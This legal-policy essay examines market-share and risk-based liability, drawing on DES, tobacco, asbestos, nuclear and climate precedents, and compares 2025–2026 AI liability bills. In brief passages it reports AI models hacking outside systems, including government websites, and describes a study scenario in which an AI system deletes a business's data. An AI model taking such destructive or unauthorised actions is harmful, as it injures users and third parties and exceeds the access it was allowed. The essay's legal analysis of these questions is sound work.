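Wisconsin's rule relies on juries to compare how badly different companies behaved. In a November 2026 study, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested how people handle a simpler version of that task. They recruited 199 Americans online and asked each to judge two of four invented incidents. In one of the four, criminals used cloned voices to fake a kidnapping, and in another, an AI system deleted a business's data.

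Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't be legally at fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants whose answers on both accidents passed an attention check, 69 (36%) put some of the blame on the AI system at least once. In 71 of the 97 answers that blamed the system, the victim or the user received part of its share in the second round. Some of this increase was unavoidable, because the remaining shares have to grow when one is removed. But in 26 of the 95 answers that the researchers could check, the victim or the user received noticeably more than that would explain.

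Three participants initially divided the fault for a leaked manuscript in the same way, putting 10% on the victim, 40% on the company, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI system. In the second round, they put 55%, 47% and 30% on the company. If the loss was $100,000 and each party paid only its own share, the company would owe $55,000, $47,000 or $30,000, depending on which participant decided.

In the last round, participants learned how their percentages would turn into money, and a calculator showed them the result. Some learned a rule with a sharp cut-off, such as one under which a victim who is 50% at fault recovers nothing. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 in the group whose rules had no cut-off. Many more should have crossed it if people adjust their findings to get the outcome they want. The researchers estimate that learning about a cut-off raised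 the proportion of answers on the victim's side of it by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). One participant raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it could owe all the damages. This participant's explanation assumed that the company had led the user to think the manuscript would be safe, which was not in the description.

These results are fairly reassuring about jurors' honesty but less so about their consistency. Each participant decided alone, though, and discussion in a real jury might bring the answers closer together. Each accident involved only one AI company, so the study did not test how people divide fault among rival developers, which jurors would have to do under Wisconsin's rule.

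Nguyen and colleagues suggest that legislators make careless deployers and users jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect the user's share from the deployer. This would not help when the blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

A victim's own fault would matter under market-share liability too. Zitzer and Ginsberg suspect that courts would have trouble combining fault with market shares. The arithmetic can be easy, though agreeing on the victim's percentage of fault is harder. If a fraud victim who lost $10,000 was 25% at fault, and a developer's share of the damages is 40%, the developer owes 40% of $7,500, or $3,000.

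### The case for judges

Judges created most of tort law, including the rule that a plaintiff must prove who injured her, so it seems odd to say that only a legislature may change that rule. Sandra Smith argued that the Illinois judges would be abdicating their responsibility for the common law if they rejected her claim. They replied that they had not hesitated to develop new tort rules before and were declining to adopt hers because it was flawed. That is a better answer than deferring to the legislature, because the judges accepted that they had the power to decide. But strict liability for products is only a partial precedent, because it removed the need to prove carelessness but still required a plaintiff to show whose product had injured her.

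A court that refuses to change the rule and defers to the legislature is also making a policy choice. If it dismisses a DES daughter's claim, she bears the whole loss and every company that sold the drug pays nothing. This doesn't show that the judges should have chosen differently. By applying the existing rule, they at least gave both sides the result they had reason to expect.

Victims may also wait a long time for a legislature to act. New York's legislature dealt with the time limit for DES claims but not the problem of identifying the manufacturer. A few rich companies can lobby against a bill much more easily than scattered victims can lobby for one.

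That imbalance gives judges a reason to decide in the victims' favour when they are unsure, because a statute can overrule them. If a court adopts market-share liability, the companies have the money to press the legislature to abolish it, whereas sick people would have to organise a campaign if the court refused. Wisconsin's legislature, for example, later restricted risk-contribution liability. But a new statute may come too late for a company that has already paid, and an industry with that much influence may get a law that takes more from victims than the court gave them.

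### Before anyone has been hurt

Nearly all of these arguments for judges assume that an injured person has sued. Judges make rules by deciding disputes, and in situation D nobody has a loss to sue over. Even governments that sued manufacturers relied on losses they had already suffered. The 46 states that settled with the tobacco industry had paid to treat people with smoking-related diseases, and St. Louis had paid to remove lead paint. Weil's proposed punitive damages would let courts charge for a catastrophe that has not happened, but only after a smaller accident.

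When there is no claimant, a court isn't refusing anyone a remedy, so the argument that refusal is a policy choice applies instead to the legislature, whose inaction leaves the public bearing the risk. Lobbying is a more serious problem here than it was with DES. DES daughters, the women exposed to the drug before birth, could campaign for a change in the law, but the victims of a future AI disaster don't yet know who they are. Courts can't make up for this, because those people can't sue either.

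Notice and reach are the strongest reasons to prefer legislatures here. A charge imposed in advance can apply only to future conduct, and the government can collect it while developers are still solvent. The argument about facts is much weaker, because an agency that sets a fee in advance must rely on forecasts. If no disaster follows, it will be hard to tell whether the fee was too high or whether it worked, so voters will struggle to judge the legislators who approved it.

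A legislature that imposes such a charge has to define who pays. It does not have to define who may claim the money, Gifford's other boundary, if the money goes to safety research, as Trout proposes. If the money goes into a fund for future victims, the legislature must decide how they qualify. It could require each victim to prove that an AI system caused her loss, or it could list the kinds of loss that count, as Parliament did with diseases in 1906.

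## What happened when legislatures wrote or rewrote the rule?

Parliament's 1906 list of diseases could make an employer pay for an illness that a worker had caught in someone else's factory. British Columbia later went much further and wrote market-share liability into a statute so that it could sue tobacco companies. Other legislatures have abolished the rule, overruled judges who divided damages by risk, or made whole industries pay without a lawsuit.

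### British Columbia sues the tobacco industry

British Columbia pays for its residents' medical care, including treatment for illnesses caused by smoking. To recover that cost in an ordinary lawsuit, the province would have to show for each smoker that a company's wrongdoing led them to smoke and that smoking made them ill. The *Tobacco Damages and Health Care Costs Recovery Act* (2000) lets the province sue for the cost of treating a whole population instead, using statistics in place of individual medical histories.

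The province still has to prove three things about each company:

1. The company broke a legal duty to people in British Columbia, such as a duty to warn them of a danger.
2. Cigarettes can cause disease.
3. The company's cigarettes were on sale in the province while it was breaking that duty.

The court must then presume that the smokers would not have been exposed to the cigarettes without the company's wrongdoing, and that smoking made some of them ill. It charges each company a share of the total cost of treating them equal to its share of cigarette sales in the province. A company can reduce its bill by disproving either presumption. If treatment cost $10 billion, a company with 30% of the market would owe $3 billion. If it proved that a third of the smokers would have smoked even without its wrongdoing, the court could lower the bill to $2 billion.

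The formula measures each company's share from the date of its own first breach of duty, so the shares can total more than 100%. Suppose company A sold 80% of cigarettes for twenty years and 40% for the next thirty, company B sold the rest, and total sales never changed. If A broke its duty throughout and B only in the last thirty years, A's share is 56% and B's is 60%. The Act has no express rule for dealing with the resulting total of 116%.

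The Act adopts risk-contribution liability for lawsuits by individual smokers. A court may consider ten listed factors, including market share, testing, warnings and leadership in the industry, along with anything else it finds relevant. The Act assigns no weights to these factors. Gifford's complaint about the vague instructions in *Thomas v. Mallett* therefore applies here too, even though a legislature wrote the list.

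The province's own claim is easier to reconcile with corrective justice than *Sindell* was. Most of what a DES maker paid went to women whom other companies had injured. The tobacco case has one claimant, the province, and every large cigarette company has almost certainly added to the province's costs. Suppose 10,000 smokers fell ill, treatment cost the same for each, and each illness came from one company's cigarettes. By the binomial calculation used earlier for DES, a company with 15% of the market would typically owe an amount within about 2.4% of the cost it had caused.

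Weinrib could reply that the companies wronged the smokers, not the province. The presumption about why people smoked is also hard to defend, since many would have smoked whatever the companies told them, and the companies have to prove how many. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Tobacco Ruling Erodes Charter* objects that the province can recover billions of dollars without proving that the companies fooled smokers or that smoking made them ill. The objection about fooling smokers has some force, but the one about illness is weaker, because the province must prove that cigarettes can cause disease, and the court must still work out how much of the cost came from smoking.

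### The companies' challenge

In 2000 a court in British Columbia struck down an earlier version of the law because it applied beyond the province's borders. The new Act took effect on 24 January 2001, and the province sued 14 tobacco organisations the same day. Several of them argued that the Act still applied beyond the province's borders, interfered with the independence of judges, and violated the rule of law.

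The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected all three arguments in *B.C. v. Imperial Tobacco Canada Ltd* (2005). The companies had said that the presumptions practically guaranteed a win for the province. The judges thought the rules were less unfair than that, because tobacco companies have advantages when smokers sue one at a time, but said that fairness was not the question before them. They said that a judge applying the Act would still weigh the evidence independently, and that protection from an unjust law lies in the text of the constitution and "the ballot box".

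The Act applies to wrongs committed long before its passage. The judges answered that Canada's constitution restricts retroactive laws only in criminal cases, and that they had already upheld a retroactive fuel tax aimed at a few airlines. They added that court rulings also apply retroactively. When the House of Lords held in 1932 that manufacturers owe consumers a duty of care, the ruling applied to ginger beer that the manufacturer, Stevenson, had already sold. This is a fair reply to anyone who objects only to retroactive statutes, but it does not answer a company that also objects to retroactive rulings.

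### How the tobacco claims ended

No court applied the market-share formula to British Columbia's claim. Every other province also sued, and smokers in Quebec separately won a C$13.7 billion judgment in two class actions. In March 2019, the three main Canadian tobacco companies sought protection from their creditors. In *Imperial Tobacco Canada Limited* (2025), the Ontario Superior Court of Justice approved a settlement of all the claims for C$32.5 billion.

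The settlement divides the bill mainly by what each company can pay. The companies hand over nearly all the cash they had accumulated, then pay 85% of their after-tax income for five years. That share falls in steps to 70% from the sixteenth year. Payments continue until the companies have paid the full amount, which the court expected to take about twenty years.

Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Canadian tobacco litigation* gives each company's liability under the Quebec judgment, so blame can be compared with payment. The table uses the court's estimate of the first payments, minus $750 million that Rothmans could keep to run its business.

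| Company | Share of the Quebec judgment | First payment | Share of first payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial Tobacco | 66% | $5.6 billion | 45% |
| Rothmans, Benson & Hedges | 20% | $5.3 billion | 42% |
| JTI-Macdonald | 14% | $1.6 billion | 13% |

Rothmans bore a fifth of the Quebec judgment but owed more than two-fifths of the first payments, so it asked for a different division of the bill. JTI-Macdonald Corp. objected in its *Responding Factum* (2025) that Rothmans's theories had played no part in the earlier negotiations. The companies settled by agreeing that Rothmans could keep the $750 million. The law had started with market shares, but the result was a charge on cash and profits, which is closer to how a government sets a tax.

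The provinces and territories will receive about $24.7 billion of the total. British Columbia's agreed percentage comes to about $3.6 billion, though the Government of British Columbia (2025) put it at $3.7 billion over about 18 years. The money began to arrive in August 2025, 27 years after the province first took legal action, according to CKPG Today's *B.C. starts receiving initial $936M payment from big tobacco settlement* (2025).

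About $6.6 billion goes directly to people with lung cancer, throat cancer or severe lung disease. The settlement needed a written rule for who qualifies, as Gifford would have predicted. In the Quebec class action over these diseases, a smoker must have smoked at least 87,600 cigarettes by November 1998, or a pack of 20 a day for twelve years. Another $1 billion pays for research and programmes to help people the direct payments don't reach.

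The settlement may do little to make the tobacco industry less harmful. In CKPG Today's *As provinces set to get smoking lawsuit cash, advocates seek more mitigation efforts* (2025), the anti-smoking campaigner Les Hagen points out that the settlement puts no further restrictions on selling or marketing tobacco. Because the later payments come from the companies' profits, the provinces now have a financial interest in continued cigarette sales. A legislature that charged AI developers a share of future profits for a past disaster would create the same conflict of interest.

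### Britain divides the risk, then reverses itself

British courts faced a similar problem with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes and that usually appears decades after exposure. When a worker has breathed in asbestos at several workplaces, doctors cannot tell which exposure caused the disease. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a victim could recover damages from any employer that had wrongfully and materially increased his risk.

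In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords had to decide how much each employer should pay. Mr Barker had worked with asbestos for two companies, one of which was insolvent, and while self-employed. The Lords held by a majority that each employer owed damages only in proportion to the risk it had created. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that someone who certainly caused an injury can't complain about paying for all of it, but that someone who only may have caused it has a better claim to pay only a share.

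Suppose four employers exposed a man to equal amounts of asbestos, his loss is £200,000, and two of the employers are insolvent. Under *Barker*, each solvent employer owes £50,000, and his family recovers half the loss. Many asbestos companies and their insurers had long since failed, so this shortfall affected many families.

Parliament reversed the result in under three months. Section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006 makes each responsible employer liable for the whole loss in mesothelioma cases and treats that as having always been the law. In the example, the family can now collect £200,000 from either solvent employer, which can then claim half from the other. If only one is solvent, it pays the full amount.

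Weinrib's argument about the hunters supports the same result that Parliament reached, at least when all the asbestos exposure came from careless employers. Each employer endangered the particular man who fell ill, and somebody certainly wronged him. But the argument fails when the disease may have come from asbestos for which nobody was to blame.

Enid Costello, whose case was decided in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), had worked in a factory office where asbestos raised her risk of mesothelioma by 18% above the risk from the general air. There was only about a 15% chance that the factory's asbestos caused her illness. The UK Supreme Court held that the *Fairchild* rule still applied, so her former employer owed full damages under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006. Under *Barker*'s proportionate rule, it would have owed about £30,500 of a £200,000 loss. Parliament's intervention to protect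 victims therefore made a company pay in full for an illness it very probably did not cause.

The Mesothelioma Act 2014, a later British statute, imposes payments on companies with even less connection to the victim. People who can't trace their employer or its insurer can claim from a special scheme. Current employers' liability insurers fund the scheme through a levy based on their market shares. An insurer may owe the levy even if it never covered an asbestos company, and paying it doesn't imply that the insurer did.

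### American states cut the rule back

Judges in Iowa, Missouri and elsewhere left market-share liability to legislatures, but when Page surveyed the states in 2019, only three had passed statutes on the subject. Ohio abolished market-share liability in 2007 and Georgia in 2009. Page suggests that these laws may have been reactions to *Thomas v. Mallett*, the lead paint decision.

Wisconsin's section 895.046 keeps a narrow version of the rule. The products must be chemically and physically identical, which includes DES but excludes lead pigments. They must carry no label or distinctive feature that identifies the maker, and the company must have sold them in the victim's geographic market. The victim must sue companies that together made at least 80% of the product, and must do so within 25 years of a company's last sale or attempt to sell.

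Page criticises the drafting. The statute does not specify whether the "geographic market" is a pharmacy, a county or the whole state. It also requires that the victim have no other lawful way to seek redress, and a court reading those words literally might turn away anyone with health insurance or workers' compensation. Page thinks the legislators probably meant only that a victim who can identify the maker must sue that maker in the ordinary way.

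The time limit also works badly for diseases that take years to appear. Page says it might have stopped Mindy Hymowitz from suing. Whether it would have depends on the company, because the 25 years run separately for each one. Hymowitz was born in about 1955 and could not sue until New York revived the expired claims in 1986. A company that stopped selling DES in 1956 would have been safe after 1981, while one that sold it until 1971 could still have faced a claim until 1996. Companies that left the market early would escape liability, even though their pills were as dangerous as those of other companies.

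In 2013 Wisconsin's legislature extended these limits to pending lawsuits, including one by Ernest Gibson. He said that lead paint had poisoned him as a child in Milwaukee, but he could not identify who had made the pigment. In *Gibson v. American Cyanamid* (2014), the federal appeals court for the region addressed two opposing constitutional arguments.

The pigment makers argued that the *Thomas* rule violated due process by making them pay for old sales without proof that their pigment had injured anyone in particular. The court disagreed, reasoning that the state's judges could rationally make companies that had created a danger bear the cost when victims could not identify the source. But it would not let the legislature take away Gibson's claim, because he already had a vested right to sue under Wisconsin's constitution and the public interest in ending such lawsuits did not justify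 removing it.

The companies could fairly complain of unequal treatment, because judges could expand liability for pigment sold generations ago but legislators could not shrink it again for the same sales. Courts apply a new common-law ruling to past events, as in Donoghue v Stevenson, but they treat an injured person's claim as something like property. A legislature can therefore usually undo a judge-made rule only for the future.

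These cases remained hard to win after Gibson's victory. In 2019 a federal jury awarded three other Milwaukee plaintiffs $2 million each for lead poisoning, but the same appeals court overturned the awards in 2021.

### Page's model statute

Page proposes a law that would adopt market-share liability where the products are physically or chemically identical and a victim, after a diligent search, can't identify the maker. The victim could sue a single company, which could then bring in its competitors. Each company would owe only its own share of the damages, based on its share of the national market, and nobody could claim punitive damages. The victim would have three years from discovering her injury to sue, with no other time limit.

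The diligence requirement addresses a problem close to situation C. If a woman learns that a bankrupt company made her mother's pills, she has a reason to hide this and sue the other companies by market share. Page's statute would have the court dismiss her case, so solvent companies would never have to cover the debts of a rival known to have caused the injury.

Page defends the national market with an example. Company A supplies 90% of one pharmacy's DES and 10% of another's, and company B supplies the rest. Two women sue for the same amount, one over DES from each pharmacy. The first pharmacy has kept its records, but the second has burned down, so the court presumes that the companies supplied it equally. Company A pays 90% of one loss and 50% of the other, an average of 70%, although it supplied half of the drug overall. Under national shares, it would pay half of each loss.

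The example shows that having good records in only some cases can distort a company's total bill. But Page also follows *Hymowitz* in holding a company liable even if it proves it could not have made the victim's pills. He admits that this departs from traditional tort law, and defends it on grounds of compensation and deterrence. If a legislature passed his statute, that would settle the argument about judicial power, but courts would still order companies like Upjohn to pay damages to women they had not injured.

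The statute would not cover AI developers, because their models are not identical. A version based on danger instead of market share would lose much of the simplicity that Page wants.

### One reactor's accident, every operator's bill

The American nuclear industry offers the closest match to situation C. Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations, and in 1975 it added retrospective premiums. If an accident does more damage than the operator's own insurance covers, the operators of all large commercial reactors must contribute, even though everyone knows whose reactor failed.

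Operators owe the same amount for each reactor, up to a cap that rises with inflation. In 2023 the cap reached about $158 million per reactor for each accident, with no more than about $25 million due in a year. For about 95 reactors, the total is about $15 billion. Estimates of $13 billion are based on an earlier cap. No accident has triggered these payments. Ordinary insurance covered the claims from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

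A nuclear operator charged for a rival's accident has a much weaker complaint than a DES maker charged for a rival's pills. It knew the rule when it ran its reactor, and the other operators have promised to pay if it has an accident. It also benefits from a limit on the industry's total liability. The leading constitutional challenge came from people living near planned reactors, who objected to that limit, not from operators objecting to the premiums. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1978.

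The arrangement is closer to mutual insurance than to damages, and it charges the other operators without treating them as wrongdoers. It also fits Simons's idea of conditional fault. One weakness is that a careful operator owes as much per reactor as a careless one, whereas Friedman's proposal for AI would make riskier developers pay more.

It is less clear that the premiums make operators watch one another, as Friedman hopes rivals would. If there were a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident large enough to require the full payment, the expected annual cost would be $158,000 per reactor, which is not much for a power station. Trout does describe effective supervision within the industry. The operators' own safety body inspects reactors and shares good practice, and it once got a company's senior executives dismissed by taking its ignored warnings to the board and the federal regulator.

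But Trout credits that success to pressure from other operators, the constant threat of government action, and the knowledge that one accident would damage public trust in all of them. After a serious accident, AI developers might also worry about government action and lost public trust, whether or not they had to share the cost.

### Charging oil companies for the past

In 2024, Vermont and New York passed laws to make fossil fuel companies pay for adapting to climate change. The laws apply to companies whose fuels led to more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions over a period that starts in 1995 under Vermont's law and 2000 under New York's. Vermont's treasurer has to estimate what those emissions have cost the state. New York set a total of $75 billion over 25 years and divides it among the companies in proportion to their emissions. A company responsible for 5% of the companies'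 combined emissions would owe $3.75 billion.

Neither state has to prove that a particular company's oil caused a particular flood. The causal link is still fairly strong, because greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere and every company on the list has added to the warming. The case for wrongdoing is weaker, because the companies sold a lawful product, mostly to people who wanted it. They owe the money even if they broke no duty.

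The economic case for a tax doesn't fill that gap, because no company can reduce its 1998 emissions. The states must instead argue that those who profited should pay, although many others also benefited from cheap fuel, including residents of Vermont and New York.

Business groups sued Vermont in December 2024, and a group of states led by West Virginia sued New York the following February. The federal government sued both in May 2025. The challengers argue mainly that global emissions are a federal matter. They have a strong precedent in a 2021 decision by the federal appeals court that covers both states, which dismissed New York City's claim for climate damages from oil companies on similar grounds. But the city had sued under state tort law, and Vermont and New York say that raising money for their own public works is different.

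A ruling on those grounds would decide which government may charge the companies, but not whether the charge is fair. The challengers also object that the laws are retroactive, which is closer to a question of fairness. American courts have allowed some retroactive charges. In 1976 the US Supreme Court let Congress make coal companies pay for black lung disease in miners who had already left the industry, because it was reasonable to spread the cost to businesses that had profited from the miners' work.

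In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), by contrast, the Supreme Court held a charge unconstitutional by five votes to four. Congress had ordered Eastern to help pay for retired miners' health care, although the company had left the coal business in 1965. Four of the five justices in the majority thought the charge took Eastern's property without compensation, because it was large, reached far into the past and bore little relation to anything Eastern had agreed to. The fifth, Justice Kennedy, relied on due process instead. Because the five did not agree on a reason, the decision gives later courts limited guidance.

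Even so, the case should worry a legislature that plans to wait for an AI disaster before deciding who pays. Eastern had at least employed the miners, whereas a developer charged for a rival's catastrophe under a law passed afterwards could argue that it had no connection with the victims and no warning that it would have to pay.

### Did the fairness objection go away?

These laws all answer the objection that judges lack the authority to create such charges. How well they answer the fairness objection depends on what else they changed. The table shows how each law treats a company that can prove it caused none of the harm it has to pay for.

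| Law | What sets the payer's bill | Does proof that it did none of the harm help? |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia's tobacco act | Market share | Yes |
| Compensation Act 2006 | The victim's whole loss, with a right to claim from other employers | Yes, but such proof is almost impossible for an employer that exposed the victim |
| Page's model statute | National market share | No |
| Price–Anderson premiums | An equal amount per reactor | No |
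| New York's climate law | Share of emissions | No, but every company charged has added to the emissions |

On this test Page's statute and the nuclear premiums look equally harsh, yet most people would find the premiums fairer. Under Page's statute, a court would award damages against a company for an injury it did not cause, while the nuclear law requires operators to keep a promise they made as a condition of doing business. The difference lies in what the payment is for rather than in the legislature's involvement, since both rules would be statutes.

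British Columbia's law deals with the objection differently, by making the province the only claimant. This removes the mismatch between companies and victims that troubled critics of *Sindell*. In situation A, a government that reimbursed thousands of people robbed by criminals using AI models could likewise sue the careless developers for the total. Each developer would be repaying a loss to which its own model had very probably contributed. The method would not work for a single catastrophe, because with one worm and five suspected developers, four would have caused the government no loss, whatever the statute said they owed.

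## What do current AI liability bills make developers pay for?

The main AI liability bills of 2025 and 2026 would make a developer pay for harm from a model that it built, released or helped to build. None of them would charge developers by share of the market or share of the risk, or make them share the cost of a catastrophe the way American nuclear operators would share the cost of a reactor accident. The same is true of the European Union's new product liability rules.

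Most of the bills change what a victim has to prove about the developer's carelessness or the model's defects. Several use "proximate cause", which means a factual cause close enough to the harm for the law to count it.

| Measure | What a developer pays for | What becomes easier for victims | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act (model bill for US states) | Catastrophic harm from a model it helped to build | They need not prove carelessness or a defect | Published July 2026 |
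| Frontier AI Product Liability Act (model bill for US states) | Harm from a defective model, if its own conduct was a proximate cause | The developer must prove that someone else's changes were to blame | Published July 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Harm from its own carelessness or its own defective product | A court may infer a defect from some incidents | In committee after its introduction in September 2025 |
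| Hawley and Murphy's bill (US Senate) | Harm from an AI agent that it designed recklessly | The bill confirms that makers can be liable for hacking by their agents | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (US House) | Harm that its own agents cause | Third parties could sue more easily | Draft, 7 October 2026 |
| S0358 (Rhode Island) | Injuries that its model causes to people who weren't using it | A court presumes the model's state of mind | In committee in June 2025 |
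| Revised Product Liability Directive (EU) | Damage from its own defective product | A court can presume a defect or a causal link | National laws due by 9 December 2026 |

### Two model bills for the states

The ARCH Act is the strict liability bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter controls on powerful AI. It applies when a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. A frontier developer is then "strictly liable for all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model".

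That clause has "a" where one would expect "its". Read alone, it could make a developer pay for a catastrophe that a rival's model caused. A later section rules this out by exempting everyone except the developers in the harmful model's "chain of development". Future of Life Institute's summary for legislators, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), also refers to harm from the developer's own model. A state that adopts the bill should change "a" to "its".

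The bill also counts deaths separately for each developer. If two companies' models each kill 60 people in unrelated accidents in the same year, neither company is strictly liable for those deaths, although a single company whose models killed all 120 would be.

The chain includes the company that trained the base model, any frontier developer that made it materially more capable, and any that released its weights. A victim can collect her whole loss from any one of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the others according to their shares of responsibility for the harm. Suppose company P trains a base model, company Q gives it dangerous new abilities, and a catastrophe does $20 billion of damage. If Q is responsible for 75% of the harm but can pay only $3 billion, P owes the other $17 billion, although its own share is $5 billion.

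P is therefore covering $12 billion of another company's debt, as the rivals would in situation C, but P's model, unlike theirs, was one of the causes of the catastrophe. Weinrib could still object that P may have been careful. Fletcher's comparison with the pilot who crashes into a house is a better answer to that objection than to the objection to charging rivals, because P, like the pilot, helped cause the damage.

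The chain includes the developer of any model from which the harmful one was distilled, which means trained on the earlier model's outputs. The bill has no exception for copying without permission, so if a competitor distilled a model against its developer's wishes and then caused a catastrophe, the original developer would be liable unless a court found its contribution too remote. The original model did contribute to the harm, but it is hard to see how its developer wronged the victims.

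A developer that releases a model's weights is also liable for foreseeable catastrophes from any version that other people make, if the harm occurs within five years of the release. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry that developers might release models openly because victims would then struggle to trace the harm. Investigators only need to identify which released model the criminals started from, not who modified it. If they can't, the victims still have nobody to sue under the bill.

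The second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers smaller injuries and more companies. It treats a frontier model as a product, so the victim must show the model was defective. Developers, distributors and deployers are jointly and severally liable, but only "to the extent the person's acts or omissions were a proximate cause".

Those two ideas don't fit together well, because "to the extent" suggests that each company owes only its own part. If a deployer contributed 10% of a victim's $1 million loss and every other company is bankrupt, the deployer owes $1 million on one reading and $100,000 on the other. The $1 million reading is more likely, because the bill lets a company that has paid seek contributions from the others, and a company that had paid only its own part would have little reason to do that. On either reading, a company that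 contributed nothing owes nothing.

The bill shifts the burden of proof on one causal question. A developer that blames someone else's changes to its model must prove that the changes were substantial and caused the harm. If the evidence is evenly balanced, that defence fails. Weinrib should have little objection to this, since he accepts that courts can shift the burden of proving causation, and the victim must first show that this developer's model harmed her.

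Developers would have to keep logs and test results for at least six years after releasing a model. Better records might have spared the DES daughters much of their trouble. If records were missing, a court could draw an inference against the developer, but only about the factors that make a model defective. For example, a court could infer from lost logs that a developer had monitored its model badly, but the victim could still lose because she couldn't prove that this model harmed her.

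### Congress and Rhode Island

The AI LEAD Act comes from Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. In the text that Congress.wiki reproduces, a person who sues over careless design must show that the carelessness was "a proximate cause of harm to the claimant". The claimant must prove this by the ordinary standard of proof. The requirement is very close to Weinrib's, because it connects one developer's wrong with one person's injury. According to PolicyRisk, the bill also treats breaches of safety law as defects and lets a court infer a defect from some incidents. Those rules help a claimant show that a product was defective, but not which developer made it.

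One provision does make a company pay for another's wrong. In their summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley explain that a deployer can be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. Suppose a hospital uses a badly designed AI system exactly as the developer instructed, and the system injures a patient, who loses $2 million. If the developer is bankrupt, the hospital owes the patient the $2 million. It can try to recover that amount from the developer, but the developer has no money to repay it.

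The hospital's complaint is reasonable, since it did nothing wrong. But it chose the system and used it on the patient, so it is more like a shop that sold a faulty ladder than a rival ladder maker. A competing AI developer, which did neither, would owe her nothing. The ARCH Act instead exempts independent deployers, so if every developer in the chain is bankrupt, victims can't collect from anyone under that bill.

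The AI LEAD Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after its enactment, even if the conduct and the harm came earlier. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a note by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, warns that this could raise concerns about due process and fairness. *Eastern Enterprises* gives those concerns some weight. But a developer would be paying for an injury that it had caused, and in many cases state law already required it to take care. The developer's objection is strongest where the bill would impose strict liability for conduct that was lawful at the time. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still with the Senate Judiciary Committee.

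Hawley proposed a new liability bill in September 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, including government websites. It would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would confirm that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to both. The bill's other sponsor is the Democrat Chris Murphy (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness, so victims would have to prove more serious fault under this bill than under the AI LEAD Act.

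Hawley explained the idea in causal terms at a Senate hearing (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). If a company recklessly makes a product and it shuts down a bank, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act also concerns a developer's own product. Wu reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) that the bill would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue, which would help someone who knows whose agent harmed her.

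Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same Senate hearing that prosecutors might struggle to use hacking laws against AI companies, because some require proof of intent and legislators wrote them with human offenders in mind. Rhode Island's S0358 deals with a similar problem in tort law. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), the bill would make a developer liable if its model injured someone who wasn't using it and a human who did the same would have been negligent or committed an intentional wrong. The developer could be liable even if it had taken considerable care. Where the wrong depends on a state of mind, the court would presume the model had it unless the developer proved otherwise.

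A corrective-justice theorist might object that when a careful developer's model injures someone, nobody has done wrong, because the model isn't a person. The nearest precedent is the rule that employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully. The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike an employee, arguably can't do wrong. But this objection is about fault, not causation, since the injured person would still be collecting from the company whose model injured her.

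Some senators were also negotiating a broader bill in September 2026. Under it, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the government block dangerous models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) explains that an earlier discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

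A duty of this kind could apply in situation D, because the government could act before anyone was hurt. But it would require developers to reduce the danger, whereas a risk charge would also make them pay for whatever danger remained.

### Europe's presumptions

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for fault-based claims, went further than the American bills in relaxing the proof of causation. The victim would have had to prove that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the AI system's output harmed her. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would have presumed that it did unless the defendant proved otherwise.

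This would have helped in a case like Ramakrishnan's example of the skipped safety test. A victim often can't show that the test would have changed the model's behaviour, because she can't see how the developer built or tested it. She would still have needed to know whose model had produced the output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

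The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024 and which remains in force, treats software, including AI, as a product and doesn't require proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it will cover products that reach the market after that date. The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A court must presume the link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

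The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, so they are closer to *Sindell* than to *Hymowitz*. Some manufacturers will pay for damage they didn't cause because they can't prove that their product wasn't the cause. But the claimant must first give the court evidence about that particular product and her injury. The presumptions would not help the victims in situation B, because a model with a one-in-five chance of having written the worm is not a likely cause of the damage.

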